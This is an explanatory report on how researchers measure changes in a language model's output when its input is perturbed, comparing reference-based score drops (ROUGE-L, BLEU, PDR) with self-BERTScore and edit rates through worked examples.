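# Measuring how much a language model's output changes when its input is perturbed: BERTScore self-similarity, edit distance and reference-based scores

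## What is compared when an input is perturbed

A language model takes a text as input and produces another text as output, such as an answer, a translation or a summary. Small changes to the input can change the output, even when a human reader would treat both inputs as the same request. Researchers measure this sensitivity by running a model on a text and on a slightly altered copy, then comparing the two outputs. The alteration is called a perturbation. Researchers study its effects mostly because benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, contain tidy text, whereas people misspell words, leave words out and phrase the same question in many ways. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports that average benchmark scores fell by as much as 21 percent when inputs were perturbed.

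Two outputs are easy to compare when each is a single word or number, because they either match or they don't. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) uses a flip rate, the share of cases with a perturbation of a given strength in which the model's answer changed. A flip rate is of little use for summaries, because two summaries of one article rarely match word for word and nearly every case would count as a flip. Comparing longer outputs requires one of several scores that measure how similar two texts are.

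Most of the notation here comes from *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses three such scores side by side. The clean input x is the unaltered text, and the clean output y is the model's output for it. The perturbed input is x', and the perturbed output y' is the model's output for that. A fifth text, the reference r, serves as the correct answer and is usually written by a person. The clean output can be wrong, because "clean" describes only the input.

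### Kinds of perturbation

Li and colleagues perturb news and biomedical articles in four ways before a model summarises them. Suppose an article contains the line "The new drug lowered deaths by 30 percent among patients over 70." The four perturbations might turn it into the following:

- Character typos: "The new durg lowered daeths by 30 percent among patients over 70."
- Word deletion: "The new drug lowered deaths 30 percent patients over 70."
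- Synonym replacement: "The new medicine reduced deaths by 30 percent among patients over 70."
- Paraphrase: "Among patients over 70, deaths fell by 30 percent with the new drug."

Swapping two letters in a word can change a language model's output partly because it changes the tokens the model receives. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and software splits text into them before the model processes it. *Tokenization* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of Washington, describes a common way to build that list, called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the pair of tokens that most often appear next to each other in a large body of text, joins them into a new token, and repeats this until the list reaches the desired size. A common word like "drug" tends to end up as one token. "Durg" probably isn't on the list, so the software splits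 it into fragments that the model has rarely seen together. According to Tran (2026), all 68 perturbations catalogued in *perturber* change the token sequence while the text still reads the same to a person.

A single letter can be enough. Niu, Mathur and colleagues (2020) give a real case in *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation*. A translation model turned the Finnish sentence "Se kyllä tuntuu sangen luultavalta" into "It certainly seems very likely", which is close to the reference, "It certainly seems probable". With "tuntuu" misspelled as "tumtuu", the same model produced "It will probably darken quite probably". (The misspelling is one letter away from "tummuu", a Finnish verb form meaning "darkens", which may be where the darkening came from.)

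Comparing y' with y makes sense only if x' still means what x meant. If a deletion removes the word "not" or the figure of 30 percent, the output should change. Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as meaning-preserving when it leaves the expected correct answer unchanged and removes no information that the answer depends on. They used a second language model to check 2,400 questions perturbed with the four riskiest kinds of edit (typos, dropped function words, merged words and split words), and it flagged five as failing this standard. The failures came from edits to words that the question's logic depended on, such as a split in "greater than". Tran applied a stricter standard, using a judge model to check whether the two texts mean the same. About 74 percent of word-level edits passed, though the test set had only six inputs. The small test set may explain some of the gap between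 these figures, but the stricter standard probably matters too, because a question can lose a little of its meaning and still have the same answer. The more lenient standard is also harder to apply to summaries, because they have no single correct answer.

The strength of a perturbation also varies between studies. Niu and colleagues misspell each word with a probability of 0.1, whereas the default for typos in *Brittlebench* is 0.5. Both count as "typos" in a table of results, but the scores are not comparable without checking the settings.

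### The running example

The same small set of invented sentences illustrates all three scores. The input is an article about a drug trial, and the model has to summarise the trial's finding in one sentence.

- Clean output: "the drug cut deaths by 30 percent in older patients"
- Perturbed output A: "among older patients the medicine reduced mortality by 30 percent"
- Perturbed output B: "the drug cut deaths by 80 percent in older patients"
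- Reference: "the drug cut deaths by 30 percent among the elderly"

All four texts are in lower case and have no punctuation, so "The" and "the" count as the same word and there is no need to decide how to count punctuation marks. Each is ten words long, so differences in length don't affect the comparison. Output A paraphrases the finding without changing its meaning. It uses different words for the drug, the reduction and the deaths, and mentions the patients first. Output B changes only one digit, but this makes the finding false.

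### Two separate choices

Scoring y' requires choosing what to compare it with and how to compare the two texts. People often treat these as a single choice because certain pairings have become customary.

A reference-based comparison scores both the clean output y and the perturbed output y' against a reference r, and measures how far the score falls from y to y'. Self-comparison scores y' directly against y. It works on any text, including text from a new domain where nobody has written correct answers, which is why Niu and colleagues tried it. However, a self-comparison score doesn't measure whether y was any good.

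One way to compare two texts is to count the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that they share. The clean output in the running example contains ten 1-grams ("the", "drug", "cut" and so on) and nine 2-grams ("the drug", "drug cut", "cut deaths" and so on), and the more of these a second text shares, the higher its score. BLEU, from machine translation, and several of the ROUGE scores, from summarisation, work this way. ROUGE-L, which Li and colleagues use, is similar but counts words that appear in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

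Another method counts how many words one would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one text into the other, with fewer edits indicating more similar texts.

Both of these methods work on the words as written, so "drug" and "medicine" are simply different. Embeddings get around that. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a trained model assigns to a word, a token or a whole text, in such a way that items with similar uses get similar vectors. The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is cosine similarity:

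$$\cos(v, w) = \frac{v \cdot w}{|v|\,|w|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For v = (3, 4) and w = (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Singh (2024) points out in the lecture notes *Natural Language Processing* that vector length biases the dot product, and dividing by the lengths removes this bias. Doubling w to (8, 6) doubles the dot product to 48, but the cosine stays at 0.96. A cosine of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

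Each of these three methods can be used with either comparison text, which gives six combinations. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* uses three of them, one for each of its scores. Niu and colleagues used a fourth, n-gram self-comparison, by computing BLEU between the two translations. BLEU can give a different value depending on which text is treated as the reference, so they computed it in both directions and took the harmonic mean. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists another embedding-based option, which represents each whole output as a single embedding and takes the cosine between the two.

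| Method | y and y' each against the reference r | y' against the clean output y |
|---|---|---|
| Shared n-grams or word sequences | Drop in ROUGE-L (Li and colleagues) or BLEU (Niu and colleagues) | BLEU between the two outputs (Niu and colleagues) |
| Edits | Drop in a score based on translation edit rate | Word-level edit rate (Li and colleagues) |
| Embeddings | Drop in BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of single tokens | Self-BERTScore (Li and colleagues); cosine of whole-output embeddings (*Robustness in Large Language Models*) |

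*Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) gives a definition that makes the independence of the two choices explicit. Given n outputs for n versions of a question, it averages s(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs of different outputs, where s can be any similarity measure. Earlier versions of the definition used BLEU or ROUGE as s, and this one allows models that judge whether one text follows from another. With only two outputs and a symmetric s, the average reduces to s(y, y'), the right-hand column of the grid.

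### Consistency and robustness

The two columns correspond to different properties of a model. Consistency is how similar y' is to y, regardless of the quality of either. Robustness is how well output quality, judged against a reference, is maintained when the input is perturbed. Both definitions follow Niu and colleagues, who measure robustness as the quality of y' relative to that of y.

In *Consistency in Language Models*, a review of the field, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found no commonly accepted definition of consistency, and some of the definitions in use contradict each other. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) distinguishes agreement between a model's own outputs under paraphrase from factual consistency (agreement with the truth), faithfulness (agreement with a source document) and self-consistency methods, which sample several lines of reasoning from a model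 to get a more accurate answer. Novikova and colleagues also separate studies that vary the input from studies that run one input repeatedly. Repeated runs can differ because models often pick their next token partly at random. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* removes this randomness by always taking the most probable token, so it cannot cause differences between outputs.

A model can be consistent and wrong. Suppose x is "What is the capital of Australia?" and x' is "Whats the captial of Australia?", and the model outputs "Sydney" both times. Consistency is perfect, but the correct answer is Canberra. Measuring robustness would not reveal the error either, because the typo did not make the answer worse. Similarly, a poor summary that stays equally poor under perturbation counts as robust. This is a reason to report the quality of the clean output alongside any measure of change.

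A model can also be robust but inconsistent. Suppose a model translates "Il pleut des cordes", a French idiom for heavy rain. It outputs "it is pouring with rain" for the clean input and "the rain is coming down very hard" for a version with a typo. A competent judge would rate both translations as equally good, although they share few words.

Niu and colleagues call consistency sufficient but not necessary for robustness. The translation case shows why it isn't necessary. Consistency is strictly sufficient only when the two outputs are identical, because identical texts get identical marks. If "consistent" means "similar according to some score", output B can count as consistent because it is nearly the same as the clean output, even though it reports the wrong result. Li and colleagues build their paper around the worry that an output can stay similar overall while a critical detail changes.

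Average accuracy over a whole test set can also stay nearly the same when rewording changes the grades on individual questions. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, graded 13 models on original questions and on paraphrases that they had checked for equivalence. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy was 52.3 percent on the original wording and 52.7 percent when they took the majority verdict across all wordings. Yet the model's answers to about 31 percent of the questions received at least two different grades depending on the wording, and gains on some questions offset losses on others.

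How much a change in output matters depends on the task. *Position* (2026) argues that we often want the same output when only the phrasing changes, or when the prompt reveals something irrelevant about the user. Faghih and colleagues agree for factual and mathematical questions, but accept that variation can be harmless or even welcome in summaries and creative writing. So there is no neutral standard for how much an output can change and still count as stable, and each of the three scores in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* has its own standard built in.

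When stability is measured by the drop in a reference-based score, an output counts as stable if it is as good as the clean output, however different it looks. With self-BERTScore, it counts as stable if it means the same as the clean output, even if the wording differs. With the edit rate, it counts as stable only if the wording is the same.

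## The view that the output should stay as good: the drop in a reference-based score

People who use a language model mostly want a good answer, and a good answer can usually take more than one form. If a typo in the article changes the clean output to output A, someone who asked for the drug trial's finding is no worse off, but output B would mislead them. Telling these cases apart requires a standard for good output, and the reference provides one.

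Comparing two outputs with each other can show that something changed, but not whether the change was an improvement. For example, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, asked Llama2-Chat whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous, and it wrongly answered "yes". When they capitalised the first letter and left out the question mark, it correctly answered "no". Self-comparison would not distinguish this correction from a change from right to wrong.

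Models can also become more consistent without becoming more robust. Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation models partly on the outputs of an earlier model. Misspellings then changed the English-to-German translations less, with the similarity between translations of clean and misspelled input rising from 73.1 to 76.5 out of 100. But the loss of quality, measured against reference translations, if anything grew from 0.68 to 0.80 on the scale they used. Someone who saw only the similarity figures would have thought the training had made typos less harmful.

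This approach requires references. Hsu and colleagues couldn't measure robustness on a collection of sentences with real mistakes by English learners because the collection had no reference translations.

### ROUGE-L and BLEU

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE-L in 2004 as one of a family of scores for summaries. It is computed from the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, which is the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other.

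The longest common subsequence (LCS) of the clean output and the reference is the seven words "the drug cut deaths by 30 percent". Output B has "80" where the reference has "30", so its LCS is the six words "the drug cut deaths by percent". Output A shares five words with the reference, but "among" comes at the start of A and near the end of the reference, so a common subsequence can't contain both "among" and "by 30 percent". Its LCS is the four words "the by 30 percent".

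Software finds this length without trying every combination. Let L(i, j) be the LCS length for the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other. L(i, j) is zero when i or j is zero. If words i and j match, then L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If they don't, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The program fills in a table of these values row by row, and the last cell is the LCS length for the full texts.

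Dividing the LCS length by the length of the output gives precision, the share of the output that the reference supports. Dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. ROUGE-L usually combines the two as an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

$$P = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(y, r)}{|y|}, \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(y, r)}{|r|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

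All the texts in the running example are ten words long, so precision, recall and F1 are equal: 0.7 for the clean output, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The three scores can differ when the lengths do. The output "the drug cut deaths" has a precision of 1, because every word matches, but a recall of 0.4 and an F1 of 0.57. A model could improve its precision by stopping early or its recall by rambling, if either were the only score used.

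BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed for machine translation in *Bleu*, measures only precision, but does so for runs of one, two, three and four words. It clips the counts, so that a word or phrase earns credit at most as often as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output made up of "the" ten times would have perfect one-word precision. The reference contains "the" twice, so clipping brings this down to 0.2. A brevity penalty (BP) does the job that recall does in ROUGE-L. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the formula as

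$$\mathrm{BLEU} = \mathrm{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where pₙ is the clipped precision for n-grams. BP is 1 for outputs at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − |r|/|y|) for shorter ones. "The drug cut deaths" has perfect precision at all four lengths, but its BP is e^(−1.5), so its BLEU is only 0.22. (Papers often multiply BLEU by 100, so a BLEU of 40 means 0.40.)

The clean output's four precisions are 7/10, 6/9, 5/8 and 4/7, which gives a BLEU of 0.64. Output B gets 0.41. Output A gets zero because it shares no run of four words with the reference, and a single zero precision makes the product zero. BLEU can be very harsh on single sentences. It is meant for whole test sets, where software adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing, so zeros are rare.

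### From a score to a drop

A score for the perturbed output doesn't by itself measure sensitivity, because it also depends on how good the model was to begin with. Niu and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical translation models. The first has a BLEU of 40 on clean text and 38 on perturbed text. The second has 37 on both. Anyone who has to translate messy text should pick the first model, since 38 is more than 37, yet it is the first model that the perturbation affects. To measure the effect separately, they divide one score by the other:

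$$\mathrm{ROBUST} = \frac{S(y', r)}{S(y, r)}$$

Here S is any score against a reference. The first model's ratio is 38/40, or 0.95, and the second's is 1. Niu and colleagues prefer a ratio to a plain difference because the meaning of a two-point drop depends on the starting score.

In their experiments, the ROBUST ratio separated models that scored almost the same on clean text. They trained three English-to-German models, each with a different way of splitting words into tokens, and the clean BLEU scores were 39.70, 39.65 and 39.85. After they misspelled about one word in ten, ROBUST was 0.74 for ordinary byte-pair encoding, 0.84 for a variant that splits the same word in different ways during training, and 0.80 for another method that also varies the splits. The ratio depends on how many words they misspelled, but the three models ranked in the same order at rates from 5 to 20 percent.

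The performance drop rate (PDR) is 1 − ROBUST. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) named it in *PromptRobust*, a paper originally titled *PromptBench*. They wanted one measure for tasks that are scored differently, so S is accuracy for classification, a word-overlap F1 for reading comprehension and BLEU for translation. A PDR of 0.2 means the model lost a fifth of its clean score, and a negative PDR means it did better on the perturbed input.

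Zhu and colleagues found large average drops, with a PDR of about a third for the attacks that replaced words. However, they perturbed the instructions with algorithms that search for damaging changes. The term "robustness" also covers results from ordinary typos, changes of case and paraphrases, which lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points in tests by Ackerman and colleagues.

Li and colleagues use ROUGE-L as S. In the running example this gives the following:

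| Output | ROUGE-L | PDR with ROUGE-L | BLEU | PDR with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.70 | – | 0.64 | – |
| A (harmless paraphrase) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| B (wrong figure) | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Both scores drop about three times as much for the harmless paraphrase, A, as for the false claim, B. Under this view, B should lower the scores more, because a person with the reference in hand would judge A no worse than the clean output and B much worse. The fault therefore lies in how ROUGE-L and BLEU compare a text with the reference, so one could keep the reference and change the comparison.

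### Good answers in other words

One remedy is to use several references and score each output against the one it matches best. Suppose a second person writes "the medicine reduced mortality by 30 percent among older patients". Output A has a ROUGE-L of 0.7 against this reference, because seven words match in order. The clean output gets 0.6 and B gets 0.5, both lower than against the first reference. Taking the better score for each output gives 0.7 for the clean output, 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B. A's PDR falls from 0.43 to zero, and B's stays at 0.14.

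That works here because the second reference happens to use A's vocabulary. A third paraphrase might match neither reference, and each additional reference takes someone's time.

Another remedy is to replace word matching with a learned metric, a model trained on human ratings of texts to predict how a person would rate a new text against the reference. Hsu and colleagues use one called BLEURT. It can give credit for "medicine" where the reference has "drug", but the score then depends on how well the metric detects which differences matter.

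Researchers who study prompt sensitivity disagree about how much difference a more lenient comparison makes. Many studies treat a measured drop as a real decline in performance. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025), for instance, uses PDR to compare ways of protecting models against altered instructions, and its formula counts an answer as correct only if it equals the expected label. If an altered instruction led a model to write "this sentence is fine" where the label was "acceptable", a strict match would record an error even though the model had judged the sentence correctly.

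Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from such rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with twelve wordings of the instructions for each, and graded the answers in two ways. The conventional method applied a fixed rule, such as comparing the probabilities the model gave to the listed options on multiple-choice tests. The other method gave a second language model the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and had it judge whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

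On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under the fixed rule ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average correlation between rankings of the same four models under different wordings also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92.

A fixed rule can also grade leniently. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rule simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent, so its results were about as stable as a judge model's.

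For short answers, this is strong evidence that rigid scoring can exaggerate sensitivity. It isn't evidence against using references, because the judge also uses the correct answer. It's weaker evidence about the drops in this report's setting. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions but not the questions, whereas a typo or deletion in an article can damage content the model needs. They also didn't test summaries. Li and colleagues suggest that valid paraphrase may explain part of one large ROUGE-L drop in their results, but a judge would have to read those summaries to check this.

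Rigid scoring explains a good deal of the measured sensitivity, but some remained under lenient grading. Human graders checked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve wordings. For 27 percent of the questions, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48 percent.

### When the clean score is low

The PDR becomes unstable when the original score, its denominator, is small. If a score rises from 0.02 to 0.06, the PDR is −2. If it rises from 0.70 to 0.74, the PDR is about −0.06, although the gain is the same size. If scores can't be negative, the PDR can't exceed 1, but it has no lower limit. Ackerman and colleagues point out the resulting asymmetry, in which a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives −7 while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 gives 0.875.

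When the clean score is zero, the PDR is undefined. This happens often if one computes it question by question, because every wrong answer scores zero. In the example with the derivative, Llama2-Chat got the original question wrong and two of its five variants right, so the calculation would divide 0.4 by zero. Leaving out such questions biases the average, since they are the ones where a perturbation can raise the score but not lower it.

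These extremes also appear in published averages. Zhu and colleagues gave Vicuna instructions that they had perturbed to lower Flan-T5's scores. For one type of attack, the average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67. A few cases with very low clean scores probably produced this average, which would otherwise mean that the perturbed instructions more than doubled Vicuna's scores.

Adding up the scores before dividing avoids much of this problem. If a test has two articles, the summary's ROUGE-L might rise from 0.02 to 0.06 on one and fall from 0.70 to 0.40 on the other. The separate PDRs are −2 and 0.43, and their average, −0.79, would indicate a huge improvement. Dividing the totals gives 1 − 0.46/0.72, or 0.36, which sensibly describes the overall drop. *PromptRobust* defines PDR using totals within each dataset, but averaging the results over many datasets and prompts can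 bring the problem back, as it probably did with Vicuna.

Ackerman and colleagues propose replacing the ratio with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions. For a clean score s and a perturbed score s′, both between 0 and 1, it is

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{s'} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{s}$$

Ackerman and colleagues divide Cohen's h by π so that it runs from −1 to 1. A rise in score from 0.1 to 0.8 then becomes 0.5, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 becomes −0.5. The measure also works when the clean score is zero. Cohen's h suits answers that are either right or wrong, and they accept that other measures may be more natural for continuous scores like ROUGE-L.

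A plain difference, S(y′, r) − S(y, r), is simpler still. It is hard to avoid with BLEURT, because BLEURT scores can be negative. Hsu and colleagues report average clean scores between −0.32 and 0.40, one as close to zero as 0.027, and a ratio of such numbers would be meaningless. However, readers have to interpret a difference alongside the clean score, which is the inconvenience Niu and colleagues wanted to avoid.

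### When drops and gains cancel

Perturbations sometimes improve an output, and these gains offset losses when PDR is averaged. Suppose one model has a PDR of 0.10 for typos, 0.02 for synonyms and −0.12 for paraphrase. Its average is zero, which looks like perfect robustness. A second model with a PDR of 0.01 for each has an average of 0.01 and looks slightly worse, even though its quality barely changes. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.08 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. Taking the absolute value after averaging wouldn't help, because the gains and losses would already have cancelled out.

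This may have affected one of the headline results in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*. For their own training method on news articles, Li and colleagues list absolute PDRs of 0.0006, 0.0015 and 0.0057 for the three types of perturbation. These average 0.0026, but the paper prints 0.0012, which would be the average if the first two values were originally negative and the third positive. They report that their method cut the average PDR by 81 percent compared with a rival method called SMART. With absolute values throughout, the reduction would be 60 percent. The discrepancy could be an arithmetic error, but another row of the same table, for SMART on biomedical articles, also matches a signed average exactly.

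Gains and losses also cancel between questions, as they did for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, Ackerman and colleagues found that perturbations lowered Mixtral's accuracy from 0.39 to 0.36. On their scale from −1 to 1, the average signed effect was −0.04 but the average absolute effect was 0.16, so most of the change did not show up in the overall accuracy. Hua and colleagues also found a very small standard deviation for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, but it describes accuracy over the whole test. In their human check of the same model and benchmark, the verdict depended on the wording for 14 percent of the questions.

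Absolute values also have a weakness, because random variation in the outputs pushes their average above zero even if the perturbation has no effect. In a signed average, random gains and losses tend to cancel. It makes sense to report both averages, the signed one to show whether quality fell overall and the absolute one to show how much it changed.

Neither measure detects a change between two equally good outputs. That is fine for someone who only wants a good answer. But *POSIX* (2024), which proposes an index of prompt sensitivity, assumes that users generally prefer the less sensitive of two models even when both do equally well on benchmarks. For example, a hospital that summarises each new trial for its staff might well want two requests for the same summary to produce the same account, not just two equally good ones.

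## The view that the output should mean the same: BERTScore between the two outputs

A perturbation can change what a reader learns from an output without making the output worse. Suppose the article about the drug trial includes the findings that deaths fell by 30 percent and that side effects doubled, and the clean output mentions only the first while the perturbed output mentions only the second. A doctor who read only the perturbed output would get a very different impression of the drug.

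If a stable output is one that keeps its meaning, the perturbed output in this case is unstable, while output A in the running example is stable despite its different wording. Self-BERTScore (SB), the BERTScore between the clean and perturbed outputs, is meant to measure this kind of stability. Li and colleagues report 1 − SB so that lower values mean more stability. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, originally designed the score to compare a model's output with a reference.

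Like other forms of self-comparison, SB needs no references, so a hospital could take the questions its staff typed last month, correct the spelling, and compare the model's outputs for the two versions.

BERTScore also gives more credit for rewording than n-gram scores and edit counts do. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU is higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for "consumers prefer imported cars", because only the first shares the words "people like" with the reference. They also ranked 560 translations of German sentences by closeness to their references. The translation "Hewlett-Packard will reduce jobs up to 30.000" had the reference "Hewlett-Packard to cut up to 30,000 jobs" and ranked 119th by human ratings, 39th by BERTScore and 441st by BLEU.

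Some good paraphrases still score badly. For the reference "There are, indeed, multiple variables at play", the paraphrase "In fact, several variables play a role" ranked 30th by human ratings but 446th by BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore is also poor at detecting factual errors, so output B would probably count as stable despite its wrong figure.

1 − SB avoids two of the problems with the PDR. It doesn't divide by the clean score, and it is never negative, so changes in different outputs can't cancel out. But like the absolute PDR, it is affected by random variation between outputs.

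### From token vectors to a score

BERTScore uses an encoder, a model that produces a vector for each token in a text. The score is named after the encoder BERT, but the usual choice for English is a successor, RoBERTa-large. Such encoders learn by filling in hidden words in large amounts of text.

The vectors are contextual, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. Older embeddings give "cut" the same vector in "the drug cut deaths" and "the surgeon cut the skin". A contextual embedding of "cut" in the first sentence should be closer to "reduced" than to "sliced". It also carries some information about word order, because the encoder uses each token's position.

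BERTScore runs the encoder on each output separately, then takes the cosine similarity between every token vector of the clean output and every token vector of the perturbed output. Software usually scales the vectors to length 1 beforehand, so the cosine is the dot product.

Suppose the clean output is "deaths fell sharply" and the perturbed output is "mortality dropped very sharply". The similarities in this table are invented, and each word counts as one token.

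| | mortality | dropped | very | sharply | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **deaths** | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| **fell** | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| **sharply** | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Highest in column** | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.98 | |

"Sharply" appears in both outputs, but its similarity with itself is 0.98 instead of 1 because the surrounding words differ.

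Each token then takes its best match in the other text. Recall is the average of the best matches for the tokens of the clean output, and precision is the average for the tokens of the perturbed output:

$$R = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t \in y} \max_{t' \in y'} \cos(t, t'), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y'|} \sum_{t' \in y'} \max_{t \in y} \cos(t, t')$$

Here t is a token of y, or that token's vector when it appears inside the cosine, and likewise for t′. The row maxima give a recall of (0.90 + 0.92 + 0.98)/3, or 0.933. The column maxima give a precision of (0.90 + 0.92 + 0.85 + 0.98)/4, or 0.913. Their harmonic mean, F1, is 0.923, which is the SB. Precision and recall have the same roles as in ROUGE-L, but near matches get partial credit, and a token's match can be anywhere in the other text.

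This procedure is called greedy matching because it matches each token to the most similar token in the other output, even if that token already has a match. In the table, both "very" and "sharply" in the perturbed output match "sharply" in the clean output. A stricter method would limit how much any one token could be reused. Zhang and colleagues tried one, Word Mover's Distance, and found no consistent improvement. On one set of German-to-English translations, the correlation with human ratings was 0.68 with greedy matching and 0.66 with Word Mover's Distance.

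Because BERTScore matches tokens greedily, it can miss repetition in a perturbed output. If a typo makes the model write the same sentence three times, each repeated token still has a close match in the clean output, so precision and recall may both stay high. BLEU would fall because it clips the counts of repeated n-grams.

### Baseline rescaling

According to *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a post by the score's developers, scores computed with RoBERTa-large often lie between 0.85 and 0.95, so an F1 of 0.923 does not indicate a near-perfect match. Cosines can range from −1 to 1, but contextual embeddings of even unrelated words tend to point in broadly similar directions.

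Baseline rescaling stretches the scale to make the numbers easier to read. If b is the average score of unrelated sentences, the rescaled score is

$$\hat{F} = \frac{F_1 - b}{1 - b}$$

A pair that scores b now gets zero, and identical texts still get 1. To estimate b, Zhang and colleagues randomly paired sentences from Common Crawl, a large collection of web text, and averaged the scores. They used a million pairs for each language and encoder according to their paper, or a million sentences (half a million pairs) according to the post, but the average would hardly differ. They computed separate baselines for each encoder layer, and for precision, recall and F1.

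The baseline for RoBERTa-large in English is about 0.83. PyPI's *BERTScore*, the documentation for the developers' software library on Python's package index, gives F1 scores for the same example texts with and without rescaling. Rescaling lowers F1 from 0.9593 to 0.7590, which implies a baseline of about 0.831. In an example in the post, rescaling lowers the average score of a set of translations from 0.9311 to 0.5758, which implies a baseline of about 0.838. The developers may have recomputed the baseline between the two.

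With a b of 0.83, the rescaled F1 in the worked example is (0.9228 − 0.83)/0.17, or 0.546. So 1 − SB rises from 0.077 to 0.454, although neither output has changed. A little algebra shows what has happened:

$$1 - \hat{F} = \frac{1 - F_1}{1 - b}$$

Rescaling multiplies 1 − SB by 1/0.17, or about 5.9, so the same difference can be reported as 0.077 or 0.454. Readers may take the first figure to mean that the outputs are almost the same and the second to mean that almost half the content has changed, but neither is a percentage of the meaning lost. A paper needs to say which scale it uses.

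Li and colleagues don't say which scale or encoder they used, but they probably either rescaled the scores or used an encoder with a much wider range than RoBERTa-large. For the language model Mistral-7B on paraphrased biomedical articles, 1 − SB reaches 0.84, so SB is 0.16, far below the 0.83 that unrelated sentences get from RoBERTa-large without rescaling. If they rescaled with a b of 0.83, the unrescaled F1 in this case was about 0.86.

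Rescaling can't change which of two models looks more stable when SB is the only score, but it can when SB is part of a sum. Li and colleagues add up their three scores, giving 1 − SB a weight of 0.8 and the absolute PDR and the edit rate weights of 0.1 each. The weight of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows the scale of SB. When they used the small model BART to summarise news articles from the XSum collection, the total was 0.2219 for their own training method and 0.2223 for its rival SMART, so theirs came out very slightly ahead. If they did rescale with a b of 0.83, undoing it would change the totals to 0.080 and 0.075, and SMART would come out ahead.

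A score of zero represents two sentences chosen at random from the web, but a clean and a perturbed output are about the same article. Even a perturbed output that gets every finding wrong will usually mention the same drug, patients and trial, so it will score well above zero. One could get a more useful lower limit by comparing the clean output for each article with the perturbed output for a different article in the same test set, since such pairs share a style and a general subject but not their content.

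### When the clean output takes the place of the reference

The formulas work the same way when neither text is a correct answer, and either output can serve as the reference without changing the ordinary, unweighted F1. Swapping the outputs turns the table's rows into columns, which exchanges precision and recall but leaves their harmonic mean the same. Unlike BLEU, this score therefore needs to be computed in only one direction.

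Precision and recall are useful separately because they show roughly what kind of change occurred. Low recall indicates that some of the clean output's content is missing. If the perturbed output had been just "mortality dropped", the best match for "sharply" in the clean output would have been "dropped", at 0.76. Recall would have been 0.86 and precision 0.91. This treats the other similarities as fixed, although in practice removing a word changes the vectors of its neighbours. Low precision indicates that the perturbed output has added something, as "very" does in the original example. Without "very", precision would have been 0.933 instead of 0.913.

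Zhang and colleagues found a related pattern in a set of shortened texts that people had rated for grammar and for how well they kept the original meaning. Recall correlated better with the meaning ratings (0.64, against 0.36 for precision), and precision correlated better with the grammar ratings (0.47, against 0.29 for recall). This is a reason to report recall alongside F1 when the main worry is that a perturbation makes summaries leave things out. But recall can also fall when a summary improves, for example when the perturbed output leaves out a false claim that the clean output contained.

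The choice of reference matters more with idf weighting, an optional setting. "Idf" stands for inverse document frequency, and its purpose is to give rare tokens more influence than common ones such as "the". If n of M texts contain a token, its weight is

$$\mathrm{idf} = \ln \frac{M + 1}{n + 1}$$

where the added ones keep the formula from breaking down for tokens that none of the texts contain. With 1,000 texts, a token that appears in 500 of them gets a weight of 0.69. One that appears in nine gets 4.6, and one that appears in none gets 6.9. Precision and recall become weighted averages of the best matches.

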